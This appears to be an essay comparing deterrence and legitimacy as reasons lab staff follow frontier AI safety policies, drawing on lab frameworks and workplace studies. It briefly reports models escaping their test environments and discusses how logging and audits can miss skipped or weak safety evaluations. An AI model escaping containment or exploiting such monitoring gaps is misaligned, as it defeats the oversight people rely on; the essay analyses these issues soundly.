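# Deterrence versus legitimacy in staff adherence to AI lab safety policies

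## What lab safety policies ask of staff, and two accounts of why people obey rules

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, publish policies on how they will test, secure, release or halt those models. Their employees have to carry out the policies, often under deadlines and pressure from close competitors. Social scientists have two main explanations for why people in that position follow rules. On the deterrence account, people obey because they expect to be caught and punished if they don't. On the legitimacy account, they obey because they believe that the rule, or whoever made it, deserves their obedience. A lab acting on the first account would check more and punish more firmly, while a lab acting on the second would make its rules fairer and explain them better. Some writers think an organisation needs both approaches, and others think that neither matters much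 compared with leaders' choices and competitive pressure.

### The policies

A frontier safety policy is a company's written commitments on testing, securing, releasing or halting its most capable AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates such models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice build a biological weapon, at which a model needs stronger protections. All twelve policies cover safeguards on deployed models, but only eight state conditions for halting development.

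Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework". Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. In it, the company promises a Risk Report every three to six months that sets out what its models can do, what protections are in place and whether the benefits justify the risks. The company also promises a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments".

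OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and during development too for one that reaches "Critical". In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI designated its Astra model as the first to reach Critical, for cybersecurity. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) said on publishing it that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

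Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0 as of December 2025) uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. These levels cover misuse, the automation of machine learning research, and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains to lab staff that California law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks or face fines. Each company's management still has to make sure that individual engineers run the required tests.

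### Four kinds of duty

Anthropic and OpenAI write their policies mostly in the first person plural, promising that "we will" evaluate and "we will" publish. The policies assign specific duties to a few roles, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy and makes judgment calls about its meaning. Other staff have to work out what the company's promises require of them. Those requirements fall into four kinds: running required tests, keeping models contained and secured, protecting confidential information, and reporting problems.

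Testing is the most developed of these. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to evaluate the capabilities of the models it covers during development and again before deployment. Staff write up the findings in one report and the safeguards in another. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The results depend heavily on how hard the testers try, because a badly prompted model can look harmless. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

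The testing duty has recently spread to training itself. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that staff complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to proceed. A second member of staff must look for weaknesses in the argument and write a dissent report, which the training team must answer, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice at the time.

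Containment and security policies aim to keep a model from escaping or being stolen. The main thing to protect is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. OpenAI requires more than one person to approve access to unreleased weights, and it logs that access. It runs models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments with restricted outgoing connections. It also screens and trains its staff and monitors for unusual activity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, pairs this containment during research with close monitoring of models in internal use.

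Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development activity and to have AI search the logs for, among other things, "concerning behavior by insiders". It recommends stricter controls for the whole industry but does not commit to adopting them alone. For models able to automate AI research, these controls would stop even a chief executive from getting around the company's rules on internal use.

The published policies cover confidentiality in less detail. In security plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) describes as non-binding, the company proposed clearance levels and role-based permissions for sensitive material such as training techniques. Anthropic also shares its unredacted Risk Reports, which contain safety information the public doesn't see, with at least 200 employees.

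How far staff may discuss such material with outsiders is disputed. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time, under which OpenAI encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organisations, and that after the dismissals "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". If the letter is right about this uncertainty, it is a problem for any theory of rule-following, because people can't fear or respect a rule whose content they don't know.

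The companies mostly allow staff to report breaches rather than require them to. Anthropic lets staff report suspected noncompliance anonymously, and OpenAI lets any employee flag a suspected safety incident. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) described OpenAI's procedure in September. Neither provision requires an employee who sees a breach to report it, although the companies' unpublished rules may be stricter.

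Some of these duties leave staff much more choice than others. An engineer cannot access the weights without a second person's approval, whatever she thinks of the rule. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Controls like these work whether or not the person they stop fears or respects them, though someone has to build them and leave them switched on. Staff have much more choice about how carefully to run a test and whether to report a colleague, so deterrence and legitimacy are most relevant to those duties.

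### Three ways a policy can fail

In an invented case, an engineer at a frontier lab is two days from a release when she finds that her team changed the model after running one of the evaluations the safety policy requires, so she must run it again. A rerun would probably delay the launch. The earlier result is already in the release file and looks fine, and she expects the new one to look much the same. Nobody else is likely to compare the dates, so she could probably skip the rerun unnoticed.

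A skipped test can still go unnoticed under heavy logging of the kind Anthropic plans, because a test that never ran leaves no entry. A person or program has to look for the missing entry.

If the engineer quietly relies on the old result, she has broken the policy. Most research on rule-following addresses this kind of failure. A lab can respond by influencing her, for example by making her more likely to be caught or by giving her better reasons to respect the rule.

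Her manager might also order or tolerate the same breach, by telling her to use the old result, noticing the missing test and saying nothing, or setting a schedule that leaves no time for a rerun. A possible real example appears in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026), which carried reporting from the *New York Times*. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about security months before the company's models escaped their test environments, and executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Whether this breached any written commitment is less clear, and OpenAI says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues. Still, more discipline for junior staff would not have addressed the problem, because junior staff had raised the alarm.

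A company can also rewrite the rule. The lab in the example might decide that small changes to a model no longer require a new evaluation, and the engineer who skips the rerun would then be complying. Rewriting a rule is not necessarily a failure. The revision of the Preparedness Framework that Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, came alongside costly new monitoring. Rewriting becomes a failure when the company drops a protection because keeping it has become inconvenient. Ordinary employees have little formal say in these changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

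Deterrence and legitimacy are theories about individuals, and they apply most directly to an engineer acting alone. They apply less well to a manager, because managers often run the system of penalties and are the authority that staff may feel bound to obey. They are least useful when a lab rewrites the policy itself, because then no one has to break a rule.

### Deterrence and legitimacy

Deterrence is rule-following caused by the expected penalty. The penalty, or sanction, may be dismissal, lost pay or a fine. The expected penalty depends on its size and the chance of being caught. In the simplest model, a person multiplies the two and compares the result with what she would gain by breaking the rule. A severe sanction therefore deters her very little if she thinks nobody will impose it. Because she relies on her own estimate of the risk, audits she has never heard of will not influence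 her, though she might be deterred by audits she wrongly believes in.

In the running example, the engineer has almost no chance of being caught, so the deterrence account predicts that she will skip the rerun unless the lab changes something, perhaps by checking a sample of release files. Deterrence can also work against safety. If a late launch is certain to hurt her standing with her manager, and a skipped test will almost certainly go unnoticed, the penalties she faces encourage her to break the rule.

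Legitimacy is the belief that an authority or rule is entitled to be obeyed, even when no one is watching. An engineer who sees the safety policy this way reruns the evaluation because she does not think her job gives her the authority to waive it.

Seeing a rule as legitimate differs from agreeing with it. If she thinks the rerun is a sensible precaution, she might well do it even without a policy, and she will comply only as long as she agrees with what the policy requires. Now suppose she has looked at what changed in the model and is convinced that the rerun is a waste of two days. If she runs it anyway because she accepts that the people who wrote the policy have the right to decide, legitimacy rather than agreement explains her behaviour.

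The distinction is easy to miss at a lab whose staff care about AI safety. A survey showing broad support for the policy would mostly measure agreement, and it might be a poor guide to what those employees do when a particular test seems pointless to them. Such cases are probably common, because engineers know their own models well and a general rule will sometimes fit a specific model badly.

Staff may also see some people's authority as more legitimate than others'. The engineer may grant a good deal of legitimacy to the safety team, some to her manager and little to the chief executive. If a manager whose authority she accepts tells her to use the old result, her sense of obligation could lead her to breach the policy. A lab that wants legitimacy to protect its safety policy therefore needs staff to regard the policy as binding on their managers too.

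On an ordinary day, a person will do the same rerun out of fear, obligation or agreement, so an observer cannot tell which motive is behind it. The motives lead to different behavior when monitoring stops or when the person disagrees with the rule.

### Four behaviours to explain

"Compliance" covers several kinds of conduct, and an account that explains one may explain another poorly. In the example, following the rule means rerunning the evaluation with proper effort and holding the release if the result is bad.

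Minimal compliance means meeting the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The engineer could run the evaluation with few attempts and weak prompts, get a reassuring score and file it with the correct date. Someone who checks only that a result exists would not notice the weak testing.

Anthropic's 2024 review of its own conduct found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer, or prompting it to reason step by step. Nothing in the review suggests that this was intentional. Anthropic had disclosed the gap in its internal report on the model and thought the risk low. The review also recorded evaluations that finished three days after their deadline. Anthropic said the delay had improved their quality, and it then lengthened the interval between evaluations. Whether a test meets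 its deadline therefore doesn't settle whether it serves the policy's purpose.

The deterrence account predicts that staff will do only what a policy's text requires when penalties depend on what an inspector can easily see. The legitimacy account predicts that this will be less common, since someone who accepts the lab's right to demand a test has little reason to undermine it. This second prediction is somewhat uncertain, because a person who defers to authority without caring what the test is for may also do only the minimum.

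Deterrence and legitimacy can both explain why someone would knowingly break the rule by skipping the rerun, and the two accounts differ mainly on how to prevent it. Neither explains breaches that come from confusion, which are likely when policies are new and change often. Anthropic traced part of its 2024 shortfall to ambiguous wording, including an unclear definition of the evaluation interval.

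Reporting a breach is different because it concerns someone else's conduct and the person who reports bears most of the burden. Suppose a colleague discovers what the engineer did. Fear of punishment gives him no reason to come forward unless the lab also punishes silence, and it may well hold him back, because he may expect retaliation or not want to get her fired. If he believes the policy is legitimate, he has a reason to want it upheld. But if he also trusts the leaders who approved the release, he may assume that they already know about the missing test and judged it unimportant.

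## The case for sanctions

People who favour sanctions argue that rule-breakers differ from everyone else mostly in what they stand to gain and lose, so the argument doesn't depend on AI engineers being unusually dishonest. The economist Gary Becker gave this idea its standard form in a 1968 essay, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). In his account, a person commits an offence if she expects to gain more from it than from using her time and resources in some other way. Becker applied this to tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, and thought it made special theories of the criminal character unnecessary. Part of the appeal for a lab is that managers can't do much about an engineer's character, but they can decide how often someone checks her work and what happens if she fails the check.

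### The rule and a worked example

Written as a formula, the deterrence account predicts that a person will comply with a rule when

g < p × L

where g is her gain from breaking the rule, p is the chance of detection as she sees it, and L is what she loses if she is caught. This version assumes that everyone who is caught pays the full loss. It also assumes that people are risk-neutral, which means that they care only about the average outcome and would treat a 2% chance of losing $1 million exactly like a certain loss of $20,000.

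Suppose an engineer finds, two days before a release, that she should rerun an evaluation. In this hypothetical example, launching on time is worth $50,000 to her, counting her bonus and her standing with her manager. If the lab catches her skipping the evaluation, it will fire her, and she will lose $1 million in unvested shares (stock she will receive only if she stays). She puts the chance of being caught at 2%, which makes her expected loss $20,000. Because this is less than the $50,000 she gains by launching on time, she skips the evaluation.

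If the lab doubles the loss to $2 million, her expected loss rises to $40,000, which is still less than she gains, so she doesn't rerun the evaluation. If the lab instead keeps the loss at $1 million and raises the chance of detection to 10%, her expected loss is $100,000, so she reruns it.

| Chance of detection (p) | Loss if caught (L) | Expected loss (p × L) | Prediction when g = $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
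| 2% | $1 million | $20,000 | Skips the test |
| 2% | $2 million | $40,000 | Skips the test |
| 2% | $5 million | $100,000 | Reruns it |
| 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | Reruns it |

The third row is there because comparing a doubling of L with raising p to 10% is a little unfair. Raising p to 10% is a fivefold increase, and a fivefold increase in L would have worked just as well, since the formula gives detection no more weight than severity.

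A lab has practical reasons to favour better detection over harsher penalties. Dismissal is usually the harshest penalty an employer has, and a lab can only take back shares it has granted. The loss is also smaller if a rival would hire the engineer and make up what she forfeited. Raising the chance of detection from 2% to 10% might only require someone to check one release file in ten, provided that the checker reliably notices a missing rerun and the engineer knows about the checks.

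### Certainty and severity

Research on crime gives another reason to favour detection. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews the evidence and accepts the conventional view that the certainty of punishment prevents more offences than its severity, but he attributes the effect to the certainty of being caught. A review of research on perceived risk published by NSI (2024) ranks likelihood first, the speed of punishment second and severity last.

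Becker knew of this pattern from people with experience of the courts and remarked that none of the prominent theories explained it. His own explanation depends on attitudes to risk. Let Y be a person's income including the proceeds of the offence, and let U be the value she places on a given income. The offence is then worth

p × U(Y − L) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

to her. Raising p by 1% and raising L by 1% add the same amount to the expected loss in money, so a risk-neutral person responds equally to both. A risk-averse person minds each further dollar of loss more than the one before, and a harsher penalty therefore affects her more than a likelier one. Only for someone who likes risk, and minds each further dollar less, does detection have the greater effect. Becker concluded that if certainty really does deter more, offenders must on balance like risk.

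That may be true of some burglars, but there is no obvious reason to think it is true of salaried engineers. In a lab, delay seems a more likely explanation. The engineer gets her reward for an on-time launch this week, while a dismissal might come months later, after an audit, and people often give distant penalties too little weight. If this is right, a quick check with a modest penalty could deter her more than a slow investigation that might end her career.

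Becker's model can also support a policy that Nagin's evidence counts against. Catching people costs money, so if offenders are risk-neutral, society can save on policing by catching very few of them and punishing those few extremely hard. A lab following this advice would run few audits and occasionally punish someone severely. Becker noted that judges and juries may then be unwilling to convict. In a lab, a colleague who notices the missing rerun could easily keep quiet if reporting it would cost the engineer her job and $1 million. If doubling the loss halves the chance that anyone reports her, her expected loss stays at $20,000, so the lab gains nothing.

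### Evidence from a call centre company

Most of the evidence on certainty comes from criminal justice, and employees who break workplace rules may respond differently from criminals. *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) analyses the most direct workplace test, a field experiment at a telephone fundraising company with 16 call centres. Callers earned a bonus for exceeding a target number of charity pledges, so they had a reason to invent some. To discourage this, the company phoned back a sample of the supposed donors and counted a pledge as suspicious if, for example, the number was disconnected or the person denied having pledged. The company deducted bad pledges from the caller's pay, and could eventually dismiss a caller with an unusually large number of suspicious ones.

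Each call-back cost as much as the original call, and the chief executive wanted to know how few the company needed. Starting in June 1994, the company checked 25% of pledges at four of the sites but told staff about only some of the results, so that it appeared to be checking 0%, 2%, 5% or 10%. Neither the callers nor their supervisors knew about this. The researchers could therefore see false pledges that callers believed had gone unnoticed.

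Some callers reacted almost at once. At the site where the apparent audit rate dropped from 10% to zero, suspicious pledges among the 39 callers in the researchers' survey rose from 81 in the first week to 124 in the second. Fickle donors do not explain this increase well, because the number of pledges that donors had changed their minds about, which was mostly a matter of luck, fell from 40 to 27 at the same site. Across the four sites, each suspicious pledge that a caller got away with in the first week was associated with about 1.3 more from that caller in the second. Over the whole experiment the figure was about 0.5, perhaps because the callers most inclined to cheat had adjusted early.

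No one told the callers that the checks had stopped, but they could work it out because deductions stopped appearing in their pay. By the researchers' rough figures, a caller who made four false pledges a week under a 10% audit rate would have no deductions in about a quarter of weeks, and three such callers would all have none in the same week less than 2% of the time. A short conversation among colleagues would have been enough to raise suspicions. A lab's staff would have much less to go on, because a lab releases only a few major models a year. To deter anyone, a lab probably has to announce its audits and tell staff what they found.

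The response was strongest when checking seemed to have stopped. Across all 16 sites, the ratio of suspicious to verified pledges averaged only about 2%, but it was about three percentage points higher when the apparent audit rate was zero than when it was 25%. The pattern was less regular at low but positive audit rates, with more suspicious pledges at a 5% rate than at a 2% rate. This suggests that a lab with no checks would benefit considerably from introducing some, but it gives little guidance on how many are enough.

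Many callers did not respond at all. Even at the site with no apparent audits, only 16 of the 39 increased their suspicious pledges from the first week to the second, and the typical caller made almost none throughout. Attitudes to the employer explain some of the difference between callers. Among those who thought relatively well of the company, each suspicious pledge they got away with was associated with 0.9 more the following week, compared with 1.6 more among those who thought less well of it. Nagin and colleagues took this to suggest that conscience restrained some employees, although fear of detection clearly restrained others.

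Another result fits poorly with the deterrence account. Callers who would struggle to find an equivalent job responded more strongly to weak monitoring than other callers did, with 1.3 extra suspicious pledges against 0.7. On that account, they should have responded less, because they had more to lose from dismissal. The researchers speculated that some of them had poor impulse control, which would explain both the cheating and the poor job prospects.

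Lab staff might respond more or less than these callers. The company had high turnover, paid about what callers could earn elsewhere and gave them little connection to the charities. People who chose to work on AI safety probably have stronger reasons of their own to do the job properly. But the callers were cheating for small sums. One suspicious pledge in the survey week was associated with about $41 more in monthly income, and a lab employee with a launch bonus may face a much larger temptation.

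### Evidence from restaurants

The second study shows what can happen when detection improves and punishment hardly changes. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) examined 392 American restaurants in five chains that installed software to detect theft by serving staff. In the most common scam, a server takes payment for a drink, moves that drink to the bill of a new customer who ordered the same thing, and keeps the first payment. The software searched sales records for such patterns and sent managers a weekly report naming the servers involved.

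The chains installed the software at different times, apparently based on when the vendor's team was available and not on how much theft a restaurant had, so restaurants still waiting for it could serve as a comparison group. The vendor also ran the software on old records, which let the researchers measure theft from before managers could see it. In the working-paper version, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) estimated that detected theft fell by 22%, or about $24 per restaurant per week. The effect seemed to grow over the first three months, although the set of restaurants with data changed over that time.

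Few managers appear to have fired anyone. Training new servers was expensive, and some managers would have had to replace a large part of their staff. Most seem to have just let servers know that the software was there. Detected theft still fell, mainly because existing servers changed their behaviour and less because of staff turnover. This is roughly what Nagin's refinement would predict, since servers were more likely to be caught but did not clearly face harsher punishment.

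The 22% figure means that most of the theft the software could detect continued. The software could detect only blatant cases, so a server who switched to a subtler method would have looked honest. But weekly revenue rose by about 7%, or $2,975, which makes it unlikely that servers merely got better at hiding theft. Pierce and colleagues suggest that servers made up for the lost income by selling more and earning more in tips, or that the software ended a good deal of theft it never recorded.

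If servers did turn to selling, the restaurants were fortunate that their pay system made doing the job better the easiest honest way to replace stolen income. But an engineer who can no longer skip a test can still run it badly.

### Who pays the penalty

The sanctions discussed so far fall on the person who breaks the rule. SB 53, the California law that holds large developers to their published frameworks, fines the company instead. According to Kodama and Chen, the fine depends on how serious the violation is, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies when a company fails to report a safety incident.

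These are small sums for the companies concerned. The law counts a developer as large only if its revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million. A company at that threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and bad publicity might cost more than the fine. Still, an executive comparing only the fine with a delay to a major launch would often find the fine cheaper.

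An engineer who skips a rerun does not pay the company's fine. Her own chance of being caught (p) and her loss if caught (L) change only if the company responds to the risk of a fine by auditing her work or disciplining her. The law can therefore deter her only through her managers, who may want the model released on time.

Sanctions might work better if more of the company's staff shared the penalty. Huo and Sooy tested a version of this idea in the laboratory in *The Effect of Sanction Target on Managers' Compliance with Regulations*. They put 369 students into groups of three, each with a manager, a coworker and an investor. The manager decided what to do with a profit of 75,000 units of play money, which participants later exchanged for small amounts of real money. The rules required the manager to pass all of it to the investor. The manager could instead pass on 80%, which stood for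 minimal compliance, or keep everything. Passing on 80% broke the rule but never led to a fine, while keeping everything carried a 50% chance of an audit and a fine.

In some groups only the manager paid the fine. In others the coworker, who had no say in the decision and gained nothing from it, also paid the same amount.

| Manager's choice | Only the manager pays (68 managers) | Manager and coworker both pay (55 managers) |
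|---|---|---|
| Passes on 100% (full compliance) | 23.5% | 9.1% |
| Passes on 80% (minimal compliance) | 47.1% | 70.9% |
| Keeps everything (non-compliance) | 29.4% | 20.0% |

Putting the coworker at risk of a fine moved managers from full to minimal compliance, but the difference in outright non-compliance was not statistically significant. In a later questionnaire, managers' choice of minimal compliance under the shared fine was associated with concern for the coworker, and no longer with concern for the investor. Huo and Sooy think the shared fine gave managers a flattering way to see a selfish choice, because passing on 80% protected an innocent colleague. By contrast, when coworkers and investors were asked what they would do as manager, they chose full compliance somewhat more often under the shared fine.

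The size of the fine, either 30,000 or 75,000 units, had no significant effect on managers' behavior. When only the manager paid, 23% kept everything under the larger fine and 34% under the smaller one, but with so few managers the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even under the larger fine, cheating was the most profitable choice on average. A manager who kept everything could expect to finish with 93,750 units, compared with 86,250 for minimal compliance and 75,000 for full compliance. The simple formula therefore predicts that every manager would keep the money, but about three-quarters did not. Caution about risk could explain minimal compliance but not full compliance, which cost the manager more money and was no safer.

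The experiment is only an indirect guide to SB 53. Its shared fine cost the manager as much as before and also penalised a colleague, whereas a fine under SB 53 comes out of the company's funds and may cost individual staff nothing. The participants were about 19 years old on average and playing for a few dollars, and the result on full compliance rests on 16 managers in one condition and 5 in the other. The experiment is more relevant to penalties a lab might design for itself, such as cutting a whole team's bonus after a breach. An engineer on such a team could justify a quick, weak test with the right date on it as a favour to her colleagues.

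### Breaches that are hard to detect or define

The call centre company could settle most doubts about a pledge by phoning the donor. An auditor can similarly detect a skipped evaluation by checking whether the rerun exists. A weak evaluation is much harder to catch. The auditor has to notice that the engineer used poor prompts or too few attempts, and then someone has to decide whether this was a breach or a reasonable judgment under time pressure.

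Each of these steps lowers the chance of a penalty. Suppose the lab audits 10% of release files, an auditor who opens a file with a weak test recognises the problem one time in five, and reviewers agree half the time that it was a breach. The chance of a penalty is then 10% × 20% × 50%, or 1%. With $1 million at stake, the engineer's expected loss is $10,000. If a quick, weak rerun saves the launch date and her $50,000, she can still expect to gain from it, even though the same audits deterred her from skipping the test. The lab would have to audit more than half of all files to change her mind.

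A lab could instead raise the penalty, but uncertain evidence makes harsh penalties hard to justify. The fundraising company generally went no further than deducting bad pledges, because honest callers had some too. The restaurant software's designers set it to miss a lot of theft because false accusations were so harmful. A lab that fired people for weak evaluations would sometimes fire them for honest mistakes, which is what the gaps in Anthropic's 2024 testing appear to have been.

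Supporters of sanctions can reasonably answer that labs could copy the call-backs, with a separate team repeating a random sample of evaluations from scratch and comparing the results. This would catch many weak tests, and nobody would have to judge the first engineer's motives at least until the lab decided on a penalty. But if a repeat costs as much as the original, as it did at the call centre, the lab would be paying for days of skilled work and computing time. Doing the repeats after release would protect the schedule, but any penalty would come later and a dangerous model might already be in use.

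A lab can write more precise rules, such as a minimum number of attempts at each task. An auditor can easily check whether staff followed such a rule, but an engineer can easily meet it by making the required number of poor attempts. Close checking may also weaken the staff's own reasons for doing the work well.

Some duties are hard to define precisely. A policy may require a new evaluation after a significant change to a model, and two competent engineers may disagree about whether a particular change is significant. When the penalty is severe, staff who are unsure what a rule forbids may also avoid things it allows, and that can be bad for safety. If OpenAI's dismissals in 2026 did leave other researchers unsure what was allowed, some of them might stop consulting outside safety organisations altogether, even in ways the company would gladly have permitted.

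## The case for legitimacy

Tom Tyler, a psychologist at Yale Law School, accepts that sanctions change behaviour but thinks they produce little obedience for the resources they require. Tyler (2005), in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, cites a review in which deterrence explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. From earlier workplace research with Steven Blader, he estimates that incentives explain around 10% of the variation in employee behaviour. Tyler (2022), in *Value-Based Self-Regulation*, criticises authorities, from police officers to company leaders, for still turning automatically to surveillance and punishment when individuals misbehave. He would prefer employees to follow rules because they think the company is entitled to make them, since such employees need much less monitoring.

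These percentages come from comparing people who see somewhat different risks, so they don't show what would happen if there were no risk at all. If everyone in a sample saw much the same risk, the percentage would be low, even if removing that risk would change behavior a lot. Removing it may well have a large effect at work, because the callers in the fundraising experiment responded most when checking seemed to have stopped. Tyler concedes in *Reducing corporate criminality* (2014) that nobody knows how much fraud companies would commit if they ran no risk of punishment. The more useful question for a lab is therefore whether legitimacy can do something that sanctions can't.

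### How fair procedure builds obligation

Tyler developed his account of legitimacy by studying how citizens respond to the law, the subject of his lecture *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice* (Tyler, 2009). He has also applied the account to employers. He thinks legitimacy comes largely from procedural justice, which is fairness in how an organisation makes decisions and treats people.

Suppose a lab's safety team is deciding how large a change to a model should trigger a new evaluation. The team can ask engineers for their views before it sets a threshold, and take the answers seriously. It can base the threshold on evidence and apply it as strictly to the flagship model as to a minor one. It can be polite to an engineer who objects and tell her honestly why it decided against her. Tyler's questionnaires cover all of this. They also separate the company's formal rules from the conduct of an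 employee's own supervisor, because the two can differ. In the studies he describes, employees thought their supervisors used fair procedures even when carrying out company policies that seemed unfair.

Tyler thinks people treat these experiences as information about their standing in a group. An engineer who gets a hearing and an honest explanation concludes that the company respects her, so she feels safe identifying with it. She becomes more willing to accept that its managers have the right to set rules, and more inclined to believe that its values resemble her own. Either belief gives her a reason to follow rules even when nobody would find out if she broke them. Tyler calls this behaviour voluntary deference.

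Tyler treats people's reactions to a procedure as separate from their reactions to its outcome, so the engineer can lose the argument about the threshold and still feel obliged to follow it. Managers have reason to like this, because a company can run out of money for bonuses, whereas fairness, as Tyler points out, is not finite in the same way. Fair procedures do take time, though, and a lab two days from a release has little to spare. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines are close to what Tyler recommends, since they would require a training team to answer a colleague's written dissent.

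The theory concerns fairness as employees see it. Staff would feel as much obligation to a manager who only seems to listen as to one who really does, at least until they noticed the difference.

Legitimacy may also matter less to people who have no direct contact with those in authority. Rorie, Simpson and colleagues tested the theory in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior* by giving professionals hypothetical corporate situations with varying details. The professionals' views of fairness and legitimacy mattered only in situations that involved direct contact with regulators. If something similar is true inside companies, an engineer who has never dealt with the people behind a safety policy may feel little obligation to them, however fairly they made it.

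### Bank staff and a national sample

Tyler and Blader's main workplace test, *Can Businesses Effectively Regulate Employee Conduct?* (2005), compared legitimacy and value congruence with the two parts of deterrence (detection and sanctions). Value congruence is the match between an employee's moral values and those she sees in the organisation.

Their first study used questionnaires from 540 employees in the US division of a multinational bank. Jobs ranged from clerical to managerial, and most respondents dealt directly with high-profile customers. The average respondent earned $84,000 and had been with the bank for 13 years, longer than OpenAI or Anthropic has existed. Blader and Tyler describe the questions in an article for NYU Stern.

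| What they measured | Example of what they asked |
|---|---|
| Compliance | How often do you follow your supervisor's policies? |
| Deference | How often do you follow policies when no one will know? |
| Rule-breaking | How often do you neglect work rules or instructions? |
| Legitimacy | Is disobeying a supervisor seldom justified? |
| Value congruence | Are your values very similar to the company's? |
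| Detection | How closely does your supervisor watch whether you follow the rules? |
| Sanctions | How much would it hurt you to be caught breaking a rule? |

The researchers also checked whether detection and sanctions worked in combination, as p and L do in the deterrence formula.

At the bank, legitimacy and value congruence were each separately associated with rule-following. Together, they explained compliance, deference and rule-breaking better than detection and sanctions did. But the employees were reporting on themselves, and someone who wanted to look conscientious could easily claim both to respect authority and to follow every rule.

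The second study partly addressed this. It covered 4,430 employees of many organisations across the United States. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence* reports that it also included 831 supervisors, who rated how well employees followed the rules.

Deterrence predicted behaviour better this time. Employees who expected their supervisors to notice what they did reported more compliance, more deference and less rule-breaking. The size of the expected penalty had a small effect, and only on compliance and rule-breaking. Research on crime also finds that certainty matters more than severity. Legitimacy and value congruence were again associated with all three behaviours, and legitimacy seemed to have a somewhat stronger effect.

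When Tyler and Blader compared the two approaches overall, legitimacy and value congruence mattered more for deference and rule-breaking, but detection and sanctions mattered more for ordinary compliance. They had not predicted the compliance result, which is an important qualification to Tyler's general claim because ordinary compliance is what most managers mean when they ask whether staff follow the rules. The deference result is more relevant to the engineer with the missing rerun, since she thinks nobody is likely to check.

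In that result, employees who felt watched also said they followed rules more when no one would know, even though being watched should make no difference then. Close supervision may build habits that last when the supervisor leaves. Or people may not separate the two situations carefully when they fill in a questionnaire, in which case the deference scores are a less pure measure of unobserved behaviour than they seem.

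Tyler, Callahan and Frost (2007) report in *Armed, and Dangerous (?)* that the supervisors' ratings also supported the argument for values. This makes it less likely that the original finding came only from employees describing themselves too favorably. But supervisors can rate only what they see or hear about, so their ratings are a poor check on what employees do when nobody is there.

Tyler later compared a broader set of "social" motives with material ones in three studies of how Americans deal with their managers, New Yorkers with the law, and Africans with political authorities. According to *Why People Cooperate*, Metapsychology's review of his book on the subject, social motives explained more of the variation in all three. The reviewer also complained that Tyler had not explained why some of these motives counted as social.

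### Police officers and soldiers

Tyler and colleagues surveyed police officers and soldiers to see whether values mattered in organisations that depend on command. Police officers and soldiers work under strict hierarchies, but they often have to make dangerous decisions with no superior present. An engineer testing a model for dangerous abilities is in a much milder version of this position, because the policy requires her to run the test but she decides alone how thoroughly to test the model.

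The researchers collected anonymous questionnaires from 119 federal agents, 90 officers in a large city police department and 210 soldiers on active duty in Iraq. Supervisors and commanders helped recruit them, and some participants passed the questionnaire on to others. Nobody knows how many people declined, and those who resented their superiors may have been less inclined to take part.

The table shows the strength of each link after allowing for the others and for characteristics such as age and education. A larger number means a stronger link, and "n.s." marks a link too weak to distinguish from chance. The last column shows how much of the variation in people's answers these factors together explained.

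| Group and behaviour | Legitimacy | Value congruence | Incentives and sanctions | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement: does the job as required | 0.11 (n.s.) | 0.48 | −0.09 (n.s.) | 17% |
| Law enforcement: follows rules | 0.28 | 0.14 (n.s.) | −0.05 (n.s.) | 12% |
| Law enforcement: defers willingly | 0.34 | 0.24 | −0.02 (n.s.) | 27% |
| Soldiers: do the job as required | 0.40 | 0.18 | −0.03 (n.s.) | 29% |
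| Soldiers: follow rules | 0.55 | 0.01 (n.s.) | 0.09 (n.s.) | 41% |
| Soldiers: defer willingly | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 49% |

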